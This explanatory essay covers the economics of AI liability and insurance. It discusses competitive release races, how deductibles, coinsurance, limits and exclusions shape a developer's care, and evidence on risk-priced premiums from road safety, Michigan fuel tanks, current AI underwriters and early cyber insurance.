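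Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model of two developers choosing when to release. A tax equal to the marginal harm from an early release corrects only part of the problem, because the first to release still wins a larger share of the market. Qi finds that the tax fully corrects the problem only when combined with a minimum safety and quality standard.

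Choi and colleagues also find that competition can cause premature releases when the law has set liability at the right level. But they identify cases where competition delays releases instead. When two developers use similar technology, each can learn from the other's release whether its own model is safe. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, and a useful model can arrive too late.

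Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more hopeful about liability. Tan models two competitors racing to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Each would lose D in a catastrophe, whichever one caused it. A competitor that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so the shared danger does not affect the decision about whether to go first. Liability does affect that decision, because it falls only on the competitor that deploys an unsafe system. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, the total loss to both competitors, would stop them from deploying systems with a negative expected value. Tan accepts that nobody could collect such a sum after the worst catastrophes, but argues that the threat would still deter developers beforehand. That seems doubtful if developers know that nobody could collect.

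*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates a developer's neglect of the danger it creates from its wish to win. Three developers share the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all their future profits, and each chooses how much computing power to use to make its models more capable. The starting figures come from an assumed scenario, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

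| Developers' behavior in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Each races and counts a third of the danger its research adds | 75% |
| Each races but counts all of that danger | 33% |
| Each counts a third of the danger, but speed no longer helps it win | 12% |
| All follow the common pace that maximizes their joint profits | 6% |

Making each developer account for all the danger it adds cuts the risk by more than half, but leaves it far above the level the developers would choose jointly. Gan leaves out losses to people outside the industry, so we can't tell from the 33% what full liability to every victim would achieve. Paying for those losses too would slow the developers further, but the prize for finishing first would still lead them to go faster than if they chose their pace jointly.

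The developers in Gan's model also speed up when safety improves. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if they kept the same pace, but it falls only to 66% because they accelerate. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, such audits can lower the risk but do not slow the race.

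A safeguard could also start a race between developers that had been holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that share the risk of a disaster. They advance at a safe pace when the risk is high enough and race when it is low enough, so lowering the risk could lead them to race. Faster progress in safety has the opposite effect in the model, so a single safeguard that makes disasters less likely could have a different result from a lasting increase in the speed of safety research.

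A developer that thinks it is losing the AI race may also take more risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. People playing a game may behave differently from a company with lawyers and a board, so this is only weak evidence about real developers.

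Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, all of them race, even though each expects to lose from AGI's arrival.

### Safety research and other limits of liability

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability cannot solve every problem, with safety research as the main example. When one developer discovers how to make models safer, others can use the idea without reducing its value to the discoverer, and the idea is hard to keep secret. Suppose a research project costs $500m and would save each of four developers $200m in expected damages. Together they would save $800m, but none would pay for the project alone, even with an exposure share of 1. Liability gives all four a reason to use the results and perhaps to share the cost, but each would prefer the other three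 to pay. Weil suggests supplementing liability with prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that in a race, it is often better to subsidize the less safety-conscious competitor, because the more careful one will not cut its own safety as much to keep up.

A developer can also increase the risk from other companies' models. Weil gives the example of Meta's release of Llama 3.1, whose parameters anyone could download. Such a release can help slower developers catch up, and the leaders may respond by rushing out new products with less care. If one of those products causes a disaster, its victims could not plausibly sue Meta. Meta's exposure share for that part of the risk would be 0, even under strict liability.

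Weil also warns that strict rules in one country could push developers to move elsewhere. Victims could still sue a foreign developer in their own country, but they might struggle to collect if it had few assets there. Treaties between countries to enforce each other's judgments would help. Liability has even less influence over governments that build or use AI, since the law often protects them from lawsuits and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

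### Payment and consent

Even if a developer paid for all the harm, that would not mean the victims had agreed to the risk. As Weil says, most of the risk from AI falls on third parties "who have no choice in the matter." In the first numerical example, the safeguard raised total harm from 10 to 17.5, and the developer kept the whole gain in welfare. The victims received damages, but nobody had asked whether they would accept more harm in return for payment. Money also cannot fully compensate someone who has died, although it may fully make up for a damaged computer.

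A defender of liability can reply that society allows many risks without asking each person who might be hurt. If drivers needed the consent of every pedestrian, almost all traffic would stop. But most people benefit from the transport system that endangers them, and the danger from any one driver is small. The reply is less convincing when a few companies expose everyone to a possible catastrophe and keep much of the profit.

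A government could respond to the objection by limiting the total risk that developers may create, as well as making them pay damages. Voters would then have some say over the risk, though that is not the same as each victim consenting to it. In the scale model, if the government had held total harm at 10 after the safeguard arrived, the developer could still have expanded from a scale of 1 to about 1.43. Welfare would have risen from 1 to 5.1, compared with 6.25 without the limit, so society would have kept nearly four fifths of the gain.

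## How do deductibles, coinsurance and limits keep an insured developer careful?

A developer that buys liability insurance passes part of its damages to the insurer, so its exposure share falls. The Soviet Union banned such insurance, according to Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). In the United States, insurers were making more than 90% of liability payments by 1990. Much of the theory of how to write insurance contracts without removing the insured's reason to take care dates from 1979, when Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* and Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* appeared.

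### What the insurer can see

Suppose a policyholder has a 10% chance of owing $100,000 and can cut the chance to 7% by spending $1,000. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces expected harm by $3,000. If the insurer can see whether the policyholder takes it, full cover doesn't weaken the incentive to do so. The insurer charges $7,000 with the precaution and $10,000 without it, so the policyholder spends $1,000 to save $3,000 on the premium.

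If the insurer cannot see whether the policyholder takes a precaution, a policyholder with full cover has no reason to take it, and the insurer has to charge $10,000. Shavell shows that cover of only $60,000 can work better. The policyholder would then pay $40,000 of a $100,000 loss, so cutting the risk from 10% to 7% saves them $1,200 on average, which is more than the precaution costs. The insurer can predict that they will take it and charge a premium of $4,200, based on the 7% risk. Shavell's policyholder, who has $150,000 and moderately dislikes risk, is better off with the smaller policy by the equivalent of about $1,800.

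This policyholder must bear at least a third of the loss for the precaution to be worth taking, because it costs a third of the harm it prevents. A precaution that cost nine tenths of the harm it prevented would be worth taking only for someone who bore at least nine tenths of the loss, which leaves little room for insurance. Partial cover therefore preserves the incentive to take the most worthwhile precautions, but not some others.

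Parra and Winter prove two general results for a risk-averse policyholder whose insurer cannot observe how careful they are. Some cover is always worth buying, because a small policy removes some risk while the policyholder still bears nearly all of the loss and so still has reason to be careful. Full cover is never best, because giving up a little of it makes the policyholder more careful and adds almost no risk.

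A contract that suits the developer and its insurer may still be bad for everyone else. In *On Liability and Insurance* (1982), Shavell proved that the state has no reason to restrict liability insurance if injurers always pay for all the harm they cause. Insurance then benefits injurers, and victims still receive full damages. But AI developers may often escape liability. If victims win only a quarter of the time, the developer and insurer have no financial reason to consider the other three quarters of the harm when they agree on a deductible, so they may choose one that is lower than would be best for society. Shavell finds that where injurers often escape liability and insurers cannot observe how careful they are, even a ban on liability insurance could be justified, although it would leave injurers with risk that they would pay to avoid.

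### What each term rewards

The release example shows how the terms of a policy differ. For the severe harm alone, there is a 2% chance of $10bn in damage. The safeguard costs $300m and halves that chance, which removes $100m of expected harm. Most of its value to society comes from preventing the catastrophe. Suppose the developer could instead buy a system for quickly shutting down a misused model. The chance of an accident would stay at 2%, but the damage would fall from $10bn to $5bn, which also removes $100m of expected harm.

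The table shows the most the developer would pay for each measure under different policies, all with a fixed premium. The last row is the policy from the first section, with a $1bn deductible, 20% coinsurance on the next $5bn and a $4bn limit.

| Policy | Developer's share of a $10bn loss | Value of halving the chance | Value of halving the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10bn | $100m | $100m |
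| Full cover | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1bn deductible only | $1bn | $10m | $0 |
| 20% coinsurance only | $2bn | $20m | $20m |
| $4bn limit only | $6bn | $60m | $100m |
| All three terms | $6bn | $60m | $84m |

A $1bn deductible gives the developer a financial reason to prevent accidents. Once the damage passes $1bn, the insurer pays for the rest, so the developer saves nothing by keeping a $10bn accident down to $5bn. Under coinsurance, the developer pays a share of all damage in the insured layer, so it saves money both by preventing accidents and by limiting their damage. With a 20% share, though, it saves only a fifth of what an uninsured developer would.

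In this example, the limit exposes the developer to the most loss, returning $6bn to it. Trout likewise expects a policy's moral hazard to depend mainly on the size of its limit. But a limit leaves the developer with the largest losses, which it most needs insurance for, and encourages care only while the developer can pay them. Huberman, Mayers and Smith (1983), in *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules*, suggest that limits exist because firms do not want to buy cover for losses they could escape through bankruptcy, rather than to encourage care.

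Holmström worked out which terms suit which kind of care. An insurer that cannot see care has to judge it from the loss. Let f(x, a) be the probability of a loss of size x when the policyholder takes care a, and let fₐ(x, a) be the change in that probability when care rises slightly. If the insurer is indifferent to risk, the best contract satisfies

1/U′(w(x)) = λ + μ fₐ(x, a)/f(x, a)

Here w(x) is the policyholder's wealth after the loss, U′ is the value to them of one more dollar, and λ and μ are positive constants. The ratio fₐ/f is negative for losses that care makes less likely. The more negative the ratio, the stronger the evidence of carelessness, and the more of the loss the policyholder should pay.

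If a developer's care changes only the chance of an accident, a $10bn loss is no better evidence of carelessness than a $2bn loss. The developer should therefore pay the same amount in both cases, and the best contract is a deductible with full cover above it. If care also makes accidents smaller, a larger loss is usually stronger evidence of carelessness, so the developer's payment should rise with the loss, as it does under coinsurance.

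Parra and Winter also consider care that affects only the size of the loss, such as bolting down furniture in an earthquake zone. The best contract then covers small losses in full and makes the policyholder bear part of the large ones, the reverse of a deductible. Insurers do not sell such policies, but the result suggests that deductibles are a poor way to encourage people to contain damage.

Testing an AI model before release mostly lowers the chance of an accident, while monitoring its use and being ready to withdraw it mostly limit the damage. A developer whose policy had only a deductible would have some reason to test but little reason to prepare for a fast shutdown.

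### Repeated losses and legal costs

A deductible can apply to each event or to the whole year's losses. Suppose a developer with a $1bn deductible pays $1bn for an accident in March. If the deductible is yearly, the developer owes nothing more until the policy renews, so a safeguard that cuts the chance of another severe harm from 2% to 1% saves it nothing. If the deductible applies to each event, the same safeguard saves it an average of $10m. A yearly deductible protects the developer better against several accidents in one year, but it removes the incentive for care just after an accident, when there may be a fault to fix.

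How much a developer pays under a per-event deductible depends on what the contract counts as one event. Suppose a flaw in a model causes losses of $5m at each of 1,000 businesses, and the developer's policy has a $10m deductible and a very high limit. If the flaw counts as one event, the developer pays $10m of the $5bn total. If each business's loss counts as a separate event, every loss is below the deductible and the developer pays the full $5bn. For a widely used model, the definition of an event could matter more than the size of the deductible.

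Yearly limits have the opposite effect to yearly deductibles. Once a developer has used up its cover for the year, it pays for every further loss itself, so it has more reason to be careful until the policy renews.

Under some policies, the cost of defending a lawsuit also counts toward the limit. Defense costs of $100m would use up a third of a $300m policy, the size reported for OpenAI. In the severe-harm example, $500m of defense costs would leave $3.5bn of the $4bn limit for damages and raise the developer's payment from $6bn to $6.5bn.

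According to *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, claims often settle earlier when legal costs count toward the policy limit and the insurer controls the defense. Every dollar spent on lawyers leaves less for a settlement, and the insurer may be liable for bad faith if it refuses a reasonable offer within the limit. Other policies let the insured firm veto a settlement, so a developer worried about setting a precedent might fight longer, even if the contract makes it share the extra cost.

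### Excluding reckless conduct

An insurer that cannot watch a developer every day may still be able to investigate after an accident. Holmström proved that any extra information about care, however unreliable, can improve a contract if it is free to collect and use. In his example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running, and the owner can write a better contract if they can tell whether the part that failed was one the repairman looked after. Investigating only after bad outcomes yields less information than constant monitoring but can save a lot of money.

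Insurers use this kind of information when they refuse to pay for reckless or deliberate conduct. Shavell explains why a firm would agree to such an exclusion. The firm wants protection because a court can find it negligent by mistake or because an employee slipped up. It does not need cover for deliberately ignoring a safety rule, because it can follow the rule for less than the cover would add to its premium.

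An AI developer's policy might exclude harm from a model that managers released knowing it had failed an agreed safety test. Suppose the policy fully covers the severe harm unless the developer leaves out a required safeguard. Leaving it out would expose the developer to a 2% chance of paying $10bn, an expected cost of $200m. The developer would therefore spend up to $200m on the safeguard, even if it removes only $100m of expected harm. An exclusion can force a developer to take wasteful precautions as well as useful ones, so the contract should require only those that are worth their cost.

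Exclusions work only for conduct the insurer can prove. Half-hearted testing, unlike a failed test, may leave no record. When a policy's wording is unclear, Shavell suggests that courts ask how much control the company had over the conduct. The more control it had, the stronger the case for letting the insurer refuse to pay.

Danzon (1985), in *Liability and liability insurance for medical malpractice*, gives an argument against making policyholders pay a share of every loss. Under a negligence rule, if courts make mistakes and defending a claim is expensive, the best policy for doctors is unlikely to include an automatic deductible or coinsurance. Shavell notes that doctors who fear a mistaken verdict may take too much care, for example by ordering unnecessary tests, and that insurance should reduce that fear. This objection is weaker for AI developers if, as seems likely, courts more often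 fail to hold careless developers liable than wrongly hold careful ones liable.

### Why a large company insures at all

The theory so far assumes that policyholders dislike risk. An ordinary person may buy insurance because a $100,000 loss would ruin them. The shareholders of a large company usually own shares in many others, so one company's loss matters much less to them. Trout treats firms as typically indifferent to risk. Holmström notes that moral hazard is then avoidable, because a firm that doesn't mind risk can bear the whole loss itself.

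Insurance also costs more than the claims it is expected to cover. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient Liability Law with Costly Insurance*, reports that premiums often include a loading, or markup, of 30% to 40% over expected claims. In the release example, $4bn of cover against the severe harm has expected claims of $80m, so at that loading the developer would pay $104m to $112m.

Parra and Winter suggest that companies buy insurance mainly for the insurer's expertise. An insurer that covers thousands of buildings knows more about preventing fires than any one of its customers, and it would be wasteful for each customer to learn the same things. A company may also buy insurance to avoid bankruptcy, because its assets are usually worth less to creditors than to the people who ran it. This seems especially true of an AI developer, since much of its value depends on researchers who could leave.

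These reasons suggest that a large developer should keep any loss it can comfortably afford. A $1bn deductible is only 2% of the assets of the developer in the release example, while a start-up with $20m might struggle to pay a $5m deductible. But if the large developer wants an insurer's expertise, the insurer has to carry some of the risk too, or it will have little reason to inspect the developer's work carefully. Under coinsurance, both pay part of every insured loss.

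Deductibles and coinsurance matter little while insurers sell the largest developers so little cover, but would matter more if larger policies became available. A $5bn policy without either would reduce the safeguard's value to the developer from $100m to $50m.

### Evidence from drivers and patients

Comparing insured people with uninsured people is a poor way to measure moral hazard. People who expect to have accidents may be more likely to buy insurance, so insured people could have more accidents even if insurance did not change their behavior. Researchers need a case where something other than people's own risk determines who is insured.

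*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) estimates how road deaths changed as compulsory insurance laws pushed drivers into buying cover. It covers all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states introduced these laws. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each percentage point fewer uninsured drivers led to about 2% more road deaths.

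Together, these two estimates imply that a typical law raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, some estimates were positive and others negative. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured after it became illegal drove more carefully, which offset part of the harm. The mixed direct estimates make the 2% figure less certain.

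Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, which require drivers to carry insurance for their own injuries and limit their right to sue each other. These laws make careless drivers less likely to pay for the harm they cause, much as a liability shield would for a developer. They found that the laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%, or roughly 2,400 to 3,200 a year across the United States. Some earlier studies had also found more deaths, but others found no clear effect and one found fewer. According to Cohen and Dehejia, those studies had not separated the effect of no-fault rules from that of compulsory insurance, which most states had introduced at the same time.

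The amount of cover may also affect how careful the insured party is. *On the Road Again*, which compares US states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states raised the minimum cover that drivers had to buy.

Health insurance research most clearly separates moral hazard from people's choice of cover. *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2017) reviews two experiments that assigned cover at random, so sicker people could not choose the more generous plans. People used less health care when they had to pay more of the cost themselves. This is strong evidence that coinsurance and deductibles change behavior, but it concerns spending after someone falls ill rather than care to prevent harm to others.

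Companies could respond to insurance more strongly than drivers do. A careless driver may die in a crash even if insured, but a developer's managers are seldom in physical danger from their own model. Companies also employ people to calculate what a precaution will save.

Other differences suggest that insurance would weaken a developer's care less than a driver's. An insurer can negotiate terms with a large developer and inspect its work, which would cost far too much for an ordinary driver. A driver's policy may also cover most of the damage from a typical crash, whereas the policies now on sale to the largest developers would cover only a few percent of a $10bn loss. The studies of drivers are good reason to expect insurance to make developers less careful, but we cannot infer from them by how much.

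## Can premiums be made to follow a developer's safeguards?

The examples of deductibles and coinsurance assumed a fixed premium, so a safeguard saved the developer money only on its own share of a loss. The safeguard also reduced the claims the insurer could expect to pay. If the insurer passes on some of that saving through a lower premium, the developer has a second reason to buy the safeguard.

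### What goes into a premium

A premium has to cover the claims the insurer expects to pay, its running costs and the cost of its capital. Capital is money the insurer holds in case claims exceed premiums, and investors want a return for putting it at risk.

Suppose an insurer covers the severe harm in the release example with 20% coinsurance and no deductible or limit. It would pay $8bn of a $10bn loss with a 2% chance of happening, so its expected claims are $160m a year. Running costs add, say, $16m. If the insurer spreads the risk widely enough to need only $800m of extra capital, and investors want a 5% annual return on it, capital adds $40m. The premium is then $216m, which is 35% more than the expected claims and within the usual range that Franzoni reported. An insurer that had to set aside the full $8bn would have to pay investors $400m a year.

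Rare and very large losses cost a lot to insure. After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes would cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit.

### How a discount replaces retained risk

A safeguard that halves the chance of the severe harm reduces expected damage by $100m. With 20% coinsurance, the developer saves $20m of that and the insurer saves $80m. If the insurer passes on 30% of its saving, the premium falls by $24m, and the safeguard is worth $44m to the developer.

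In general, if the developer pays a fraction c of each loss and the insurer passes on a fraction d of its saving, the developer's reward as a fraction of the harm prevented is

c + d(1 − c)

With 20% coinsurance (c = 0.2) and 30% of the insurer's saving passed on as a discount (d = 0.3), the developer receives 44% of the safeguard's $100m benefit. A policy with a fixed premium would need 44% coinsurance to give the same incentive, and the developer would then pay $4.4bn of a $10bn loss instead of $2bn. A discount can therefore preserve the incentive for care while the developer keeps less of the risk. If the insurer passed on its whole saving, the developer would receive the full $100m, however small its coinsurance.

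The insurer has to believe in the safeguard before it will discount the premium. If it thinks there is only a 30% chance that the safeguard is in place and works as described, it expects to save $24m and would lose money on any larger discount.

### Past claims and inspections

Insurers can judge a policyholder's risk by its past claims, a method called experience rating. This rewards every precaution that prevents accidents, even if the insurer never sees it. In a summary of their work written for the Cato Institute, law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue cite evidence that experience rating in workers' compensation insurance has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

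Severe AI accidents are too rare for an insurer to learn much about a developer's safeguards from its accident record. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a particular safeguard. Suppose also that a developer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a severe accident if it has the safeguard, and an 82% chance if it doesn't. After ten years without a severe accident, the insurer should raise its estimate from 50% to only about 53%.

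The other way is to inspect the policyholder's controls and set the price accordingly. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear power industry, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium using a rating from those inspections. Trout also cites a US study of car insurers that offered possible discounts to drivers who agreed to monitoring. The drivers who accepted were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer once monitored.

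### Michigan's fuel tanks

A change in Michigan law provides some of the strongest evidence that risk-priced premiums can prevent accidents. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly gas stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund to cover these costs. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank a year, whatever the tank's age or condition, and fuel taxes provided most of the funds' money.

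By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

Private insurers charged much more for risky tanks. One insurer's base price in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a previous leak added 10% to 20%. For a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks, replacing them a year earlier saved about $3,300 in premiums, more than the roughly $2,700 it cost the owner to bring the expense forward.

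| State | Insurance after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, risk-priced | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | Public, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | Public, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell in all three states as owners replaced or upgraded old tanks to meet new federal standards. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved over $400m in cleanup costs. About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from sites that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from sites that eventually closed. Michigan did not close a larger share of its sites than Illinois, but the ones it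 closed had leaked more.

Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because failing to report a leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day and buyers usually tested the soil before a purchase. Another concern is that Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Only one state switched, so it is hard to rule out another change that affected Michigan alone. Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

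The study compares risk-priced insurance with flat-priced insurance. It is good evidence for replacing a flat premium with one that follows risk, but it does not show whether insured owners were more careful than uninsured owners would have been.

### Can insurance make a firm safer than no insurance?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) think premiums can often be made to follow a firm's safeguards, and argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers could sometimes regulate safety better than the government does. Insurers have expertise and a stake in preventing losses, and they can attract customers by requiring a cheap precaution and lowering the premium by more than the precaution costs. If the insurer instead offers a discount for the precaution, firms that can take the precaution cheaply will do so and the others can pay the higher premium.

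The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disputed this in 2022. They argued that much of what insurers do about safety only limits the moral hazard that their own policies create. Trout reports their view that a deductible is a part of the loss that the firm has not insured, so the care it encourages is not a benefit of insurance.

They also argued that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $5m helping a developer install a safeguard that cuts expected claims by $80m. When the policy is up for renewal, a rival that spent nothing can charge the safer developer $5m less. The first insurer may never recover its money, so it has less reason to spend it.

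Trout's framework is meant to identify when each side is right. It compares how much less care firms take because of moral hazard with how much more care insurers bring about through pricing, monitoring and safety research. Insurance has the most room to help where firms were too careless before they bought it, perhaps because they were overconfident, racing competitors or unable to pay for the harm they might cause. Trout works for AIUC, which would gain from wider use of AI insurance, but finished the research before joining and received no funding from the company for it.

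Suppose an overconfident developer puts the chance of the severe harm at 1% when it is really 2%. Without insurance, it would value a safeguard that halves the chance at $50m, although the true saving is $100m. With 20% coinsurance, it would expect the safeguard to save it only $10m on its own share of the loss. If the insurer knows the true risk and passes on 80% of its $80m saving, the developer also gets a $64m discount. The safeguard is then worth $74m to the developer, so insurance has made it more careful. If the insurer passes on only 30%, the total is $34m, and insurance has made the developer less careful. The insurer has to pass on at least half of its saving to undo the moral hazard.

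Without insurance, a well-informed developer that could pay for all the harm would value the safeguard at $100m. If it were insured, a premium discount could at most restore that value.

Trout then looks at what makes insurers put effort into safety. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100m than to smaller ones. Insurers that have agreed to cover catastrophic risks also study them in advance, because they cannot wait to learn from losses. Specialist insurers tend to do better on this than general ones, and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Trout doubts that such an insurer for AI catastrophes will appear unless the government requires developers to buy large policies.

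Research on pollution insurance partly fits this pattern. Trout cites studies in which cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while cover for serious spills and leaks seemed to reduce harm. However, the Michigan study, one of those behind the second finding, had no uninsured firms for comparison.

Liability insurers can also save money without making anyone safer, by helping customers avoid blame. After cyberattacks, for instance, some insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, so that no evidence of negligence would exist. Trout argues that strict liability reduces this problem, because a firm that has to pay regardless of fault gains less from hiding carelessness.

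Strict liability also matters to the premium because an insurer charges only for harm that its customer might have to pay for. Under a negligence rule with accurate courts, a careful developer would not be liable for its residual risk, so its premium would not include that risk.

### Why AI is harder to price than a fuel tank

An insurer can check a tank's age and wall thickness, which change little in a year, but a developer's models change constantly. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes a yearly policy that covers the whole developer instead of a particular model. A big change, such as training a more advanced model or letting anyone download one, would lead the insurer to reassess the risk and the price. Smaller changes could still make a safeguard useless between assessments, and a developer that adds a safeguard halfway through the year might have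 to wait until renewal for its discount.

Insurers can sometimes price a new danger even when it has caused few losses. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. According to Trout, the insurers' figure was roughly right. AI has the advantage that testers can attack a working model cheaply, which nobody can do with a reactor. But an insurer cannot tell from a good industry-wide estimate which developer deserves a lower price.

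Tests of AI models do not yet give insurers a good basis for tying premiums to safeguards. A study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that most tests measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers need to know how often it fails in use (reported in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Developers may also train models in ways that raise their scores on well-known tests without making them more reliable. Discounts based on those scores would give developers even more reason to do this.

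Controls that exist mainly on paper are a similar problem. Many companies that told cyber insurers they used an extra login check had not set it up properly, according to *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an article by the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership. An AI developer could likewise run a thorough safety review for the insurer's visit, then rush the next release. Closer inspection would help, but developers worry that insurers will use internal data against them in a claim dispute. Insurers also have a reason not to inspect closely, since a client may sue an insurer that finds a flaw and does nothing about it.

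Shared failures raise premiums, and a customer's own safeguards can do little to prevent this. Suppose an insurer covers 100 businesses that use the same model, and each has a 1% chance of losing $10m. Expected claims total $10m. If the failures are independent, the chance of claims above $40m is less than 1%. If a single fault would hit all 100 businesses at once, there is a 1% chance of a $1bn loss, and the insurer needs far more capital. A business that supervises its AI carefully would still pay most of its share of the cost of that capital, because only the model's developer could remove the fault.

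Competition can also push premiums away from the true risk. Insurers entering a new market sometimes charge too little to win customers and collect data on losses. A careless developer may then pay about as much as a careful one until large claims arrive. Weil is more optimistic, because an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. But that prospect deters underpricing less when losses are rare, because an insurer can underprice for many years before a large claim arrives.

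The law professors Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will manage to price AI safety in a way that encourages developers to reduce risk. Trout accepts that premiums may depend mostly on crude measures, such as a company's size, its industry and how widely customers use its models. Premiums based on these measures would still discourage excessive activity, because a developer that doubled its scale would pay more. But they would not reward care, since a developer that bought the $300m safeguard would pay the same as one that did not. An insurer could partly make up for this by refusing to cover developers that lack certain safeguards.

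### What AI underwriters inspect in 2026

Underwriters decide whom an insurer will cover and at what price. Insurance Thought Leadership describes a small group of companies that sell cover for AI and agree little on what to measure.

| Company | What its cover or price depends on |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Whether a model stays above an agreed level of accuracy |
| Armilla | Evaluations of AI systems, of which it has done more than 500 |
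| AIUC | A certificate based on thousands of simulated attacks |
| Testudo | Data on AI lawsuits |
| Cowbell | AI factors added to its rating of cyber risk |
| Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox | Revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims |

Like much of the market, the companies in the last row sell ordinary technology insurance with AI added to the policy and do not test the customer's models.

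AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, links safeguards to insurance most directly. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that systems passing the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. Among other things, the audit covers a company's written policies, data handling and ability to respond to incidents, according to AgentInsured, a website about insurance for AI agents. AIUC's first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

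No published loss data show how large such a discount should be. An insurer would need to know that systems with better test results cause fewer or smaller losses, and how large the difference is. Insurance Thought Leadership said it had seen no public demonstration of this link. Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, acknowledged part of the problem in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They described good risk models for the most advanced AI systems as a critical missing piece, which AIUC and others were trying to build.

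Data on smaller losses may come soon. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Insurers could use these losses to learn which controls prevent common mistakes by chatbots and agents. The losses would be less useful for learning which controls prevent a $10bn cyberattack, unless the same controls prevent both.

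Weil suggests that until insurers know exactly how much each safeguard reduces risk, they charge more when a developer's models are hard to assess. Developers could lower their premiums by sharing test results and letting outsiders examine their systems. But Gallagher Re warns that without better tests, insurers may treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety, which would favor the largest companies whether or not they were careful.

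Sources also disagree about who should do the testing. Weil trusts insurers more than auditors whom developers choose and pay, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. Insurance Thought Leadership would prefer an independent body, since test results are not independent when the company selling the insurance produces them. AIUC certifies a system and then arranges cover from the insurer Beazley. Weil's argument applies fully to this arrangement only if the company doing the testing also loses money when claims are high.

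For the largest developers, today's small policies limit what any premium discount could achieve. A $300m policy, the amount reported for OpenAI, would cost $30m a year if the premium were 10% of the limit. Even if the $300m safeguard in the release example halved that premium, the developer would save only $15m a year, one twentieth of the safeguard's cost.

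## What did cyber insurance achieve by pricing safeguards?

Insurers have tried to price digital safeguards since 1997, when they began selling cyber insurance. A typical policy pays a company's own costs after an attack, such as investigating it, restoring data and replacing lost income. It also covers lawsuits from people whose data the attackers stole. The market's history is evidence of whether premiums can make companies run their computer systems more safely.

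### From audits to questionnaires

The first cyber insurers had almost no loss records. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes how AIG priced cover for attacks that knock a website offline. Its underwriters compared these attacks to fires and asked technology executives how often the attacks might happen and how long recovery would take. The AIG executive in charge later called the result "a complete guess."

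Early insurers did inspect their customers closely. AIG took 25% off the premium of a customer that passed an outside security audit. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping clients prevent losses.

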